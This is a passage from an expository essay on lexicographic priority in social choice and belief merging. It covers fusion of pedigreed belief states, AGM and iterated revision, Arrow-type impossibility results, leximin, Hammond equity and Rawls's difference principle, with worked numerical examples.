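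A doctor who would give up a tenth of a point of survival for a large enough saving does not put survival strictly first, and a finite weight describes this preference better than bands or thresholds do. Bands make more sense when the highest-priority score is too imprecise to separate nearby options, provided the bands are at least as wide as the typical error.

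## How do ranked sources combine their beliefs?

A ship's engine has stopped because of a fuel blockage, an electrical fault or a cooling failure, and an engineer considers these causes likely in that order, with the blockage first. Logicians represent a person's beliefs, or *belief state*, as a weak order of possible situations, with the most plausible at the top. The person believes whatever is true in all the top-ranked situations, and holds the conditional belief "if p, then q" when q is true in all the most plausible situations in which p is true. The engineer therefore believes that the fuel is blocked, and would believe in an electrical fault if somebody ruled out a blockage.

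Combining beliefs has the same form as combining preferences, with "more plausible" in place of "better". A tie means that neither situation is more plausible than the other, and Arrow's theorem still applies.

### Storing the source with the opinion

Maynard-Reid and Shoham (2001), in *Belief Fusion*, consider agents who each hear from some of the available sources. The sources have a strict order of credibility, and each agent combines them by the lexicographic rule. Suppose there are three sources:

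| Source | Credibility | Ranking of causes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor log | 3 | electrical and cooling tied, then fuel |
| Engineer | 2 | fuel, electrical, cooling |
| Trainee | 1 | cooling, electrical, fuel |

The captain has spoken only to the engineer, and so ranks the causes, from most to least likely, as fuel, electrical, cooling. The first officer has read the log, which ranks fuel last and ties the other two, and has spoken to the trainee, who ranks cooling above electrical, so the officer's ranking is cooling, electrical, fuel. When they pool their sources, the log overrides the engineer, so fuel comes last, and the engineer overrides the trainee, so electrical comes above cooling. They should therefore conclude that the fault is electrical, although neither of them had ranked that cause first.

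They can't reach this conclusion by deciding which of them is more credible. Neither has any ties for the other to break, so whoever took priority would impose their own ranking. The officer relies on both the best source and the worst, and no single credibility rank for the officer reflects that.

Maynard-Reid and Shoham's solution is a *pedigreed belief state*, which records which sources support each comparison. To compare two situations, an agent finds the most credible supporter on each side, and the better-supported side wins. If neither side has a supporter, the situations tie. Merging two agents' states, which Maynard-Reid and Shoham call *belief fusion*, works the same way:

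| Causes compared | Captain | Officer | After fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel and electrical | fuel (engineer) | electrical (log) | electrical (log) |
| Fuel and cooling | fuel (engineer) | cooling (log) | cooling (log) |
| Electrical and cooling | electrical (engineer) | cooling (trainee) | electrical (engineer) |

Maynard-Zhang (formerly Maynard-Reid) and Lehmann prove in *Representing and Aggregating Conflicting Beliefs* that, to merge their beliefs, agents need to keep only the winning comparisons and the rank of the highest-ranked source supporting each. A source overruled within one agent's group stays overruled after a merger because the source that overruled it is still present. With 1,000 situations and 50 sources, this reduces storage from up to 50 million entries to about a million.

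### Why the order of merging doesn't matter

If one agent has heard the sources in a set S₁ and another those in S₂, fusion gives the beliefs of an agent who has heard every source in S₁ ∪ S₂. Fusion therefore has three properties of set union:

- It is *idempotent*: merging with the same agent twice has the same effect as merging once.
- It is *commutative*: merging A with B gives the same result as merging B with A.
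- It is *associative*: merging A and B and then adding C gives the same result as merging A with the merger of B and C.

Maynard-Zhang and Lehmann give the example of a robot that controls a spacecraft and receives reports from several centres on Earth. The robot may have to act before all the reports arrive, and its final beliefs shouldn't depend on which centre's report arrived first.

If an agent doesn't store the source of each opinion, the order in which opinions arrive can change the result, as Suzuki and Tojo (2004) point out in *Fusion of Pedigreed Preferential Relations as Beliefs*. Suppose the agent starts with the log's ranking and lets each new source break the remaining ties. If the trainee speaks before the engineer, the ranking becomes cooling, electrical, fuel, and no ties remain for the engineer to break. If the engineer speaks first, it becomes electrical, cooling, fuel.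 If the agent does store the sources, the engineer's opinion replaces the trainee's whenever it arrives.

Fusion also preserves whatever the agents agree on, even if they share sources. The lexicographic rule does the same whenever groups merge.

### Learning a fact as fusion with an expert

The standard theory of belief revision, known as AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, describes how a person should respond to new information p. The person accepts p and believes whatever is true in all the most plausible situations where p is true.

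Maynard-Reid and Shoham show that AGM revision is the fusion of a novice and an expert, where all the expert's sources are more credible than the novice's. Suppose the expert believes p and nothing more specific. The expert's top layer then contains exactly the situations in which p is true, all tied. The novice's ranking breaks those ties, so the top layer of the fused ranking consists of the novice's most plausible situations in which p is true, as AGM revision prescribes. For example, if an expert tells the captain only that the fuel isn't blocked, the captain comes to believe that there is an electrical fault.

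The expert's ranking of the situations in which p is false has no effect on this result, so AGM doesn't need to specify it. But that ranking matters if p later turns out to be false. AGM therefore doesn't settle how to revise beliefs repeatedly, and logicians have proposed various rules for this.

One is Craig Boutilier's *natural revision*, which moves the most plausible situations that fit the new information to the top and keeps the rest in the same order. Suppose the captain ranks the causes fuel, electrical, cooling, from most to least plausible, then learns that the fuel isn't blocked and later that the electrics are sound. The first report moves electrical to the top. The second moves fuel back to the top, since it is now the most plausible non-electrical cause, so the captain believes that the fuel is blocked. If the reports arrive in the opposite order, the captain ends up believing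 in an electrical fault. Either way, the captain believes something that one of the reports denied. If the reports instead come from two sources more credible than the engineer, fusion keeps both, so the result is a cooling failure in either order.

Maynard-Reid and Shoham prove that regrouping the steps under Boutilier's rule can produce contradictory beliefs. They compare fusion with several other rules for repeated revision, including one by Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl, and find that the results of those rules all depend on the order of the steps.

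Rules for repeated revision usually accept each new report even if it contradicts earlier ones, in effect treating each new source as more reliable than all the previous ones. Delgrande, Dubois and Lang (2006), in *Iterated revision as prioritized merging*, argue that there is no reason to do this if the world isn't changing. If three friends leave phone messages about a party you missed, the order of the messages doesn't matter. Historians may even prefer an older account because its author was closer to the event. Delgrande and colleagues would instead give each report a priority based on how reliable its source is. A report's reliability is different from how likely its content is to be true. "The fuel is fine and the pump is running" can't be more likely than "the pump is running", but it can be more reliable if it comes from a better source.

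### When equally credible sources conflict

Maynard-Reid and Shoham assume that no two sources are equally credible. Maynard-Zhang and Lehmann allow ties in credibility, so they need to distinguish disagreement between equally credible sources from a tie in plausibility. For example, if everyone in a group is indifferent between two films, the group may as well take a passer-by's advice, but if the group is split, a stranger's opinion is a poor reason to choose one of them.

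The basic statement is "there is reason to think x more plausible than y", where x and y are situations. If there is reason in only one direction, the favored situation ranks higher. If there is reason in neither direction, x and y tie, and if there is reason in both, they are in *conflict*. The relation must be transitive and also negatively transitive: if there is no reason to rank x above y, and none to rank y above z, there is none to rank x above z. Together, these conditions sort the situations into ranked layers, and the situations within each layer are either all tied or all in conflict.

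To combine sources, the rule collects each source's opinion about a pair unless a more credible source has a view on that pair. It then adds whatever follows by transitivity. The order of these steps matters. Suppose the most credible source ties a and c and puts both above b. Of two equally credible sources below it, one agrees and the other puts b above a and c. If we combined the two lower sources first, a would be above b and b above c, so a would be above c. By the same reasoning, c would be above a. The result would be a conflict between a and c, although no source ranks one above the other. Applying the top source's opinions first removes the lower sources' opinions about b, so a and c remain tied.

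### Which of Arrow's conditions goes?

Maynard-Zhang and Lehmann say their rule gets around Arrow's theorem "in a satisfactory manner". It satisfies versions of Arrow's conditions that they adapted to allow for conflict, but it violates two of the original conditions.

Suppose two equally credible engineers rank the causes as follows:

| Engineer | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | fuel, electrical, cooling |
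| 2 | cooling, fuel, electrical |

Engineers 1 and 2 both rank fuel above electrical. But engineer 1 ranks electrical above cooling, and engineer 2 ranks cooling above fuel. By transitivity, there is reason to rank electrical above fuel, so all three causes are in conflict. The rule violates weak Pareto because the outcome doesn't put fuel above electrical, even though both engineers do. If engineer 2 adopts engineer 1's ranking, the outcome does put fuel above electrical. Neither engineer's view of that pair has changed, so the rule also violates IIA.

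Such cases are common. If two equal sources each rank three situations strictly, and all possible orders are equally likely, all three situations end up in conflict half the time. In a third of all cases, this happens even though the sources agree on how to order one pair.

The adapted Pareto condition requires only a reason to rank fuel above electrical, and there may also be a reason for the opposite ranking. The adapted version of IIA applies only to pairs that aren't in conflict. The ban on dictators applies only when all sources are equally credible, and a source counts as a dictator only if its strict opinions always prevail uncontested.

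Some such loss is unavoidable if the outcome must consist of layers. If we read each conflict as a tie, the layers form a weak order. With equally credible sources, the rule then accepts every profile, always returns a weak order and has no dictator, so by Arrow's theorem it must violate weak Pareto or IIA. The agreement rule satisfies both conditions, but its outcome need not consist of layers. Here it would rank fuel above electrical and leave cooling unranked against both.

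Maynard-Zhang and Lehmann defend the extra conflicts by arguing that disagreement can follow from a chain of opinions as well as from a direct clash. This is unconvincing in the case of the two engineers, because the only reason to rank electrical above fuel comes from joining one engineer's opinion to the other's, and both engineers reject that ranking.

Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez (2016), in *Impossibility in Belief Merging*, prove a version of Arrow's theorem for combining belief states instead of preferences, including belief states represented by weak orders. The merged beliefs always include those of one source, the dictator, but other sources can add detail where the dictator has no opinion. The theorem requires that sources can hold sufficiently varied rankings. It doesn't apply if each source only asserts a statement, because that just divides situations into those that fit the statement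 and those that don't.

### Counting supporters

The rule so far produces the same conflict when equally credible sources split a thousand to one as when they split one to one. Maynard-Zhang and Lehmann therefore add a threshold, the minimum share of sources at a given level of credibility that must support an opinion for it to count. As before, a source's opinion on a pair counts only if no more credible source has an opinion on that pair. The thousand prevail if the threshold is just over one half, while a threshold of zero gives the original rule.

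Majorities can form a cycle, as in Condorcet's example, and the rule then treats all the situations in the cycle as in conflict. The rule may also have to add missing comparisons to restore the layers. For the two engineers, only the opinion that fuel ranks above electrical has more than half the support. Nothing ranks above fuel or cooling, so they tie in the top layer, and electrical goes below. This keeps the ranking the engineers agree on, but it also puts cooling above electrical, which only engineer 2 believes.

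Abstentions make it harder for either side to reach a majority. If only one of ten top-ranked sources has a view about a pair, that view fails a majority threshold, but it still stops all the less credible sources from deciding the pair.

Merging also requires more storage when the result depends on how many sources support each opinion. Two agents may have heard the same source, so they have to record which sources support each opinion to avoid counting any of them twice. They must also keep opinions that fall short of the threshold, because later agents may add enough support to change the result.

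### Sources that are only partly ranked

Suzuki and Tojo extend fusion to sources whose credibility can't always be compared. In one of their examples, two detectives have four suspects, P, Q, R and S. Fingerprints at the scene match everyone except S. An old man with poor eyesight says that Q bought the weapon and that R was elsewhere. A child says that P was near the scene. The fingerprints are more credible than either witness, but the witnesses can't be ranked against each other.

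Their method divides the sources into *chains*, sequences in which each source is more credible than the next. It combines the sources in each chain and keeps only the comparisons on which all the chains agree:

| Sources in the chain | Suspects, most plausible first |
|---|---|
| Fingerprints, then the old man | Q, P, R, S |
| Fingerprints, then the child | P, then Q and R, then S |
| Common to both | P above R, and all three above S |

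No suspect ranks above P or Q, so the detectives should investigate those two first. The method drops the old man's view that Q is more likely than R to be the culprit, because the child has no view on that pair. The priority operator would keep his view if we treated the child's lack of one as a tie. If the two witnesses were equally credible, Maynard-Zhang and Lehmann's rule would put P and Q in conflict at the top, followed by R and then S.

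Suzuki and Tojo also let each source leave situations unranked, which makes even two sources hard to combine. A less credible source's opinions can form a cycle with those of a more credible one, even if the two don't contradict each other about any pair. Suzuki and Tojo therefore consider every way of adding as many of the less credible source's opinions as possible without creating a cycle, and keep only the comparisons that all the results share. They acknowledge that they have no effective general procedure for computing this, that there are other ways to reach a single result, and that their model can't record conflicts. The merged ranking keeps every comparison made by a source that outranks all the others, but it may be empty if there is no such source.

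### Many weaker sources against one stronger one

In all of Maynard-Zhang and Lehmann's rules, a source with a view on a pair overrides any number of less credible sources. They say that a rule without this feature would need fundamentally different assumptions.

Strict priority has a serious limitation when credibility means how often a source is right, because several lower-ranked sources can together provide stronger evidence than the best one. Suppose yes and no are equally likely at first, the best source is right 90% of the time, and two others are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. If the best source says yes and the other two say no, the odds in favour of no are 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 to 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.9, or 16 to 9. No therefore has a probability of 64%, but the priority rule selects yes. Strict priority makes more sense if the lower-ranked sources copy one another, or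 if the best source is almost never wrong.

Fusion also assumes that all the agents rank the sources in the same order of credibility. If the captain trusted the engineer more than the log and the officer did the reverse, pooling their sources wouldn't settle what they should believe. Maynard-Zhang and Lehmann note that rankings may also change over time or, as with the physicists and geologists on the climate committee, vary with the subject. Singleton and Booth (2022), in *Who's the Expert?*, study a harder problem in which nobody knows the sources' expertise in advance and each source may know about some topics and not others, so the reports are the only evidence about both the world and whom to trust.

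## Can priority go to a position instead of a named input?

Every priority order so far has ranked particular inputs, such as P above Q or the sensor log above the engineer. Leximin instead gives priority to a position, starting with whoever is worst off, so it can be applied without ranking the inputs by name.

Suppose three people would have these levels of welfare under two options:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
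|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| y | 3 | 6 | 7 |

The lexicographic rule with the priority order 1, 2, 3 picks x, because person 1 has 3 either way and person 2 is better off under x. Leximin compares the sorted levels, which are 3, 5, 8 for x and 3, 6, 7 for y. The lowest levels are equal and the second-lowest is higher under y, so leximin picks y. The second-lowest level belongs to person 3 under x and to person 2 under y. *Leximax*, which starts from the best-off person, compares 8 with 7 and picks x. Total welfare is 16 under both options, so adding up welfare gives a tie.

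As the example of Ann and Ben showed, leximin treats people alike. It also satisfies strong Pareto. Suppose nobody is worse off under x than under y, and take the k people with the lowest levels under x. None of them has a higher level under y, so y's k-th lowest level can't be above x's. If somebody is strictly better off under x, the levels have a larger total under x, so the sorted lists must differ, and x has the higher level at the first difference.

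Lexicographic priority does not by itself imply a personal dictator. Leximin, for example, rejects a change that would raise one person from 9 to 10 and lower another from 2 to 1, whoever the two people are. *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) defines leximin as the dictatorship of the least favoured position that isn't indifferent.

The economist Amartya Sen proposed leximin as a completion of *maximin*, which compares only the lowest levels. Maximin is the positional counterpart of the top-rank-only rule and fails strong Pareto in the same way. For example, it ties levels 1 and 5 with levels 1 and 9.

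### What has to be comparable

Arrow's rules take only rankings as input. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Leximin doesn't add utilities, but it requires information about who is worse off than whom, which rankings don't contain.

Sen therefore let the inputs be numbers, one for each person under each option, and used an *invariance condition* to specify how much the numbers mean. The condition lists the changes to the numbers that must leave the outcome alone:

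- *No comparability*, Arrow's assumption: we may apply a different increasing function to each person's numbers.
- *Comparable levels*: we may apply any increasing function, but it must be the same one for everybody.
- *Comparable gains*: we may add a different constant to each person's numbers and multiply everyone's by the same positive number.

Subtracting 6 from person 2's numbers in the example gives levels of 3, 2, 5 under x and 3, 0, 7 under y. Each person's ranking and the sizes of their gains and losses stay the same, so the sums still tie. But leximin now picks x, because the lowest level is 2 under x and 0 under y. Squaring all the original numbers instead gives 9, 64, 25 under x and 9, 36, 49 under y. Leximin still picks y, but the sums are now 98 and 94, which favours x. Leximin therefore needs levels that are comparable across people, and the sum needs gains that are.

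Subtracting 6 also shows that leximin violates Arrow's version of IIA, because the outcome changed even though nobody's ranking of x and y changed. For numerical inputs, IIA has to require instead that the outcome for x and y depend only on people's levels under x and y, and leximin satisfies it. In *Interview of Peter J. Hammond* (Mongin 2019), Hammond, an economist, describes this version as independence of interpersonal comparisons that involve irrelevant alternatives.

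If every profile is possible and options must tie when everyone has the same level in both, then under the new IIA the ranking of two options can depend only on their two lists of levels, as d'Aspremont (1985) proves in *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings*. He repeats an example of Sen's that makes relying only on levels look doubtful. A tax takes a rich person from 10 to 8 and raises a poor person from 4 to 7. In another case, a cheerful motorcyclist falls into a ditch and drops from 10 to 8, while a miserable pedestrian who enjoys the sight rises from 4 to 7. Any rule that uses only levels must treat the tax and the accident alike, and both are improvements under leximin.

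### One kind of conflict or six

The two-person case shows where the new information changes Arrow's result. Suppose that strong Pareto holds, that only the lists of levels matter, and that person 1 is better off under x and person 2 under y.

Under Arrow's assumption, we can turn any such conflict into any other by transforming each person's numbers separately, so the rule must settle them all the same way. It can't treat them all as ties. The pair (3, 4) stands for an option that gives person 1 a level of 3 and person 2 a level of 4. If (3, 4) tied with (1, 9), then (2, 4) would tie with (1, 9) too, so (3, 4) and (2, 4) would tie, which violates strong Pareto. So either person 1 wins every conflict or person 2 does, and the winner is a dictator.

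If levels are comparable, we can also ask how one person's levels compare with the other's. Let x₁ be person 1's level under x, and so on. Leaving out ties, the four levels can stand in six different orders, and no function that we apply to everybody alike can turn one order into another. The rule may therefore settle each kind of conflict differently:

| Levels from lowest to highest | Leximin picks | Leximax picks |
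|---|---|---|
| y₁, x₁, x₂, y₂ | x | y |
| y₁, x₂, x₁, y₂ | x | y |
| y₁, x₂, y₂, x₁ | x | x |
| x₂, y₁, x₁, y₂ | y | y |
| x₂, y₁, y₂, x₁ | y | x |
| x₂, y₂, y₁, x₁ | y | x |

A rule that always favours person 1 would pick x in every row, and comparable levels do not exclude it. Kevin Roberts characterised the possible rules in 1980. According to his restatement in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (2006), if levels are comparable and gains are not, the ranking follows the level of one individual in each option, whom the rule picks out by name, by position or by both. For example, a rule might follow whichever of persons 1 and 2 is worse off and ignore person 3. Anonymity is needed to exclude names, so that the rule picks out the individual by position alone.

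These results differ from Arrow's theorem because they allow levels to be compared between people, which makes rules like leximin possible, and require anonymity, which then excludes personal dictators. Without the comparisons, anonymity would exclude every rule. Hammond (1976), in *Why ethical measures of inequality need interpersonal comparisons*, similarly concludes that without such comparisons the only possible orderings of income distributions are dictatorial, so no ethical measure of inequality exists.

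### Hammond's equity condition

In another 1976 paper, Hammond characterised leximin using a condition now called *Hammond equity*. It applies when two people disagree about x and y and everyone else has the same level under both. If one of the two is worse off than the other under both options, then the option that person prefers is at least as good. In symbols, if y₁ < x₁ < x₂ < y₂, then x is at least as good as y.

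Leximin is the only rule that satisfies Hammond equity, strong Pareto and anonymity, given IIA for levels and a rule that covers every profile. For two people, d'Aspremont's proof takes only a few steps:

1. By anonymity, we can write each option's lower level first. Let x be (a, b) and y be (c, d).
2. If a = c, strong Pareto ranks the options by their higher levels, as leximin does.
3. If not, let x be the option with the higher minimum, so that a > c. We have to show that x is better.
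4. If b is at least d, strong Pareto puts x first.
5. If b is less than d, choose two levels e and f with c < e < f < a, and add a third option z with the levels (e, f). Both levels of x exceed both levels of z, so strong Pareto puts x above z. Since c < e < f < d, Hammond equity makes z at least as good as y. By transitivity, x is above y.

For example, if x = (2, 2) and y = (1, 100), z could be (1.2, 1.5). Then x is better than z under strong Pareto, and z is at least as good as y under Hammond equity, even though moving from y to z raises the worse-off person by only 0.2 and lowers the other by 98.5. Leximin is severe because Hammond equity doesn't limit how much the better-off person may lose.

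The proof for larger groups builds on the case of two. Hammond (1979), in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, shows that if a rule follows leximin whenever all but two people are indifferent, it must follow leximin everywhere. Suppose three people have the levels 1, 9 and 9, and an alternative would give them 2, 3 and 3. We can get from one to the other by affecting two people at a time:

- Move from (1, 9, 9) to (1.5, 3, 9). Only persons 1 and 2 are affected, and the lower of their levels rises.
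- Move from (1.5, 3, 9) to (2, 3, 3). Only persons 1 and 3 are affected, and the lower of their levels rises again.

Each step is an improvement under leximin for two, so by transitivity (2, 3, 3) is better than (1, 9, 9).

### Leximin or leximax

D'Aspremont and Gevers derive leximin from IIA, strong Pareto, anonymity, comparable levels and *separability*, which means that people whose level is the same under every option have no influence on the ranking, whatever that level is. They do not assume that the worse-off person should win.

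In the conflicts that Hammond equity covers, one person is worse off than the other under both options. The four levels always have the same order, so an increasing function applied to everybody can turn any such conflict into any other. In a larger group the function also changes the bystanders' levels, but separability lets us ignore them. Anonymity makes it irrelevant who the two people are. The rule must therefore settle all these conflicts in the same way. The argument with (3, 4), (2, 4) and (1, 9) again rules out a tie in all of them, so either the worse-off person always wins or the better-off person always does.

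The rule is leximin in the first case, by the proof above, and leximax in the second, by the mirror image of that proof. To single out leximin, d'Aspremont and Gevers add a condition of *minimal equity*, which requires only that the rule not be leximax. A planner who accepts the other conditions and sides with the worse-off person in one conflict of this kind must therefore do so in all of them.

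D'Aspremont and Gevers use an equity condition slightly stronger than Hammond's, because it requires the worse-off person's option to be strictly better. They call such considerations "extremist" and mention that John Harsanyi had produced cogent examples against them. Surprisingly, their result rests on no extreme assumptions. Separability and minimal equity look mild, and the sum of welfare satisfies both. IIA, strong Pareto, anonymity and comparable gains characterise the sum, so they conclude that the sum and leximin differ only in which comparisons the planner can make.

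### Other positions

If we drop separability, priority can also go to a position between the lowest and the highest. Gevers (1979), in *On Interpersonal Comparability and Social Welfare Orderings*, and Roberts studied rules that satisfy strong Pareto, anonymity and comparable levels. Under each of these rules, the outcome always follows the strict preference of one position, such as the lowest, the highest or the third from the bottom. D'Aspremont calls this an analogue of Arrow's theorem, with a *rank dictator* in place of a personal one.

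An example is a rule for three people that compares the middle level first, then the lowest, then the highest. Suppose persons 1 and 2 have levels (4, 6) under one option and (2, 9) under the other, and person 3 has the same level under both. If person 3 is at 0, the middle levels are 4 and 2, and the rule picks (4, 6). If person 3 is at 10, the middle levels are 6 and 9, and the rule picks (2, 9). The rule violates separability because its choice depends on the level of person 3, whom the choice doesn't affect.

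Priority for the middle position makes more sense when the inputs are judges and the numbers are grades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes *median grading*, in which an odd number of people grade the options and each option is ranked by its middle grade. This satisfies all of Arrow's conditions once we restate them for grades, and no person is a dictator. It depends on everyone meaning the same thing by "good" and "acceptable". If people can have very different thresholds for awarding a grade, the grades carry no more information than rankings would, and a close relative of Arrow's theorem applies.

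The two panels that each preferred one entry but reversed that preference when merged were using the median, so a rule of this kind can violate extended Pareto. Leximin always satisfies it. If each of two groups finds x at least as good as y, we can move the groups from y to x one at a time. By separability, neither move makes things worse, and a move is a strict improvement if the group being moved strictly prefers x. In Arrow's framework, IIA and strict extended Pareto forced the inputs into a strict priority order. When levels are comparable, a rule can satisfy strict extended Pareto without giving any person priority over another.

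The positions below the leading one may have no fixed priority order. Gevers showed that a full priority order of positions exists as long as no two people have the same level within an option, and he gave a counterexample with ties. One such rule for three people compares the lowest levels first. If those are equal, it prefers an option in which only one person is at the lowest level, then compares the highest levels, then the middle ones. Without ties, this is the order lowest, highest, middle. But the rule ranks the levels 1, 2, 3 above 1, 1, 9, even though the lowest levels are equal and the second list has the greater highest level. The rule satisfies strong Pareto and anonymity, and it depends only on comparisons of levels.

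### A small gain against large losses

Suppose one person is at 1 and a million others are at 100. Leximin prefers an alternative that lifts the one person to 1.01 and drops the million to 2. This is the main objection to leximin and to any absolute priority for the worst off, and the rice example illustrated it too.

D'Aspremont argues that we cannot avoid this result by using leximin only for conflicts between two people and leaving larger conflicts to some other principle. Suppose we divide the gain of 0.01 into a million parts. In each step, the worst-off person gains one part and a different person falls from 100 to 2. If leximin is right about every step, transitivity makes it right about the whole sequence, in which the worst-off person gains 0.01 and a million people fall from 100 to 2.

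A defender can reply that "small gain" and "large loss" have no meaning if only levels are comparable, since an increasing function can make the gain from 1 to 1.01 as large as we like. This answers the objection if we can't compare gains. D'Aspremont and Gevers doubt that a planner can compare only levels. They grant that levels might seem easier to find out than gains, but call this advantage "illusory" once we compare people at all. Anyone who can tell that the millionth person is better off than the first can usually also tell that falling from 100 to 2 is a disaster.

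According to d'Aspremont, a 1978 proof by Deschamps and Gevers shows that if both levels and gains are comparable and there are at least three people, strong Pareto, anonymity, separability and minimal equity allow only leximin and rules that always prefer the larger sum. Continuity then excludes leximin, which no real-valued function represents. But always preferring the larger sum has the opposite fault to leximin's, because it lets one person fall from 2 to 1 so that 2,000 people at 100 can each gain a thousandth.

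The rules in between each give up one of the conditions. Roberts's example, a weighted average of the mean level and the lowest level, gives up separability. With equal weights, the choice between (4, 6) and (2, 9) again depends on the bystander, person 3. The rule picks (2, 9) if person 3 is at 0 and (4, 6) if person 3 is at 10.

Another rule, one of the Kolm–Pollak functions, is separable. It gives a person at level w a score of −e⁻ʷ and adds up the scores, so a unit of welfare counts for much more at the bottom. Lifting one person from 1 to 2 can justify lowering 34 people from 100 to 5, but not 35. If we double all the welfare levels, the limit rises from 34 people to 2,577. So this rule gives a definite answer only if welfare has a natural unit, which requires more than comparable levels and gains. Giving the worst off substantial but limited priority seems most plausible in the case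 of the million people at 100, but supporters of this view have to accept that welfare has a natural unit or explain why they don't need to.

Harsanyi offered a different argument for summing utilities. Someone who follows expected utility theory, and who has an equal chance of being anyone in the society they choose, would pick the society with the highest average utility. For a fixed population, that society also has the highest sum. Hammond, whose condition is used to argue for leximin, told Mongin that he agrees with Harsanyi's argument but would use a different concept of utility.

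### Rawls's order of principles

The philosopher John Rawls is leximin's best-known source of support, although he did not defend it as a rule for welfare. His *difference principle* requires social arrangements to bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) says this criterion of fairness is "very different" from the maximin rule for choices under uncertainty, and he gives reasons for the criterion that don't rely on that rule. If those reasons succeed, Harsanyi's argument about choices under uncertainty doesn't refute the principle.

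Rawls also changed what the planner compares. His theory measures how well off people are by an index of *primary goods*, such as liberties, opportunities, income and the social bases of self-respect, not by the satisfaction they get from these goods. This helps with a problem that d'Aspremont takes from Elisha Pazner. Observers may disagree about whether Ann under x is better off than Ben under y, and if we combine their comparisons under conditions like Arrow's, one observer becomes a dictator. Rawls avoids this by supposing that the parties to a fair agreement settle on one index for everybody.

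Within this theory, the difference principle comes last. D'Aspremont sets out the order:

1. Everyone has equal basic liberties, as extensive as possible.
2. Offices and positions are fairly open to all.
3. The remaining primary goods are distributed to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

This is a lexicographic rule whose inputs are criteria, and positional priority operates only within the third criterion. A gain in income for the poorest can't justify taking away anyone's vote, so the order of the criteria protects the better off against some of the losses that leximin would impose. It does not protect their income, because the third criterion still gives absolute priority to the worst-off position.

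For income, Rawls's supporters can appeal to *chain connection*, the assumption that whatever raises the prospects of the worst-off group also raises those of the groups between it and the top. Where it holds, no available arrangement helps the poorest slightly by ruining the middle classes. Shenoy and Martin use the assumption to prove that two versions of the difference principle are equivalent. But whether it holds depends on the economy, and where it fails, the difference principle still ranks the slight gain to the poorest first.
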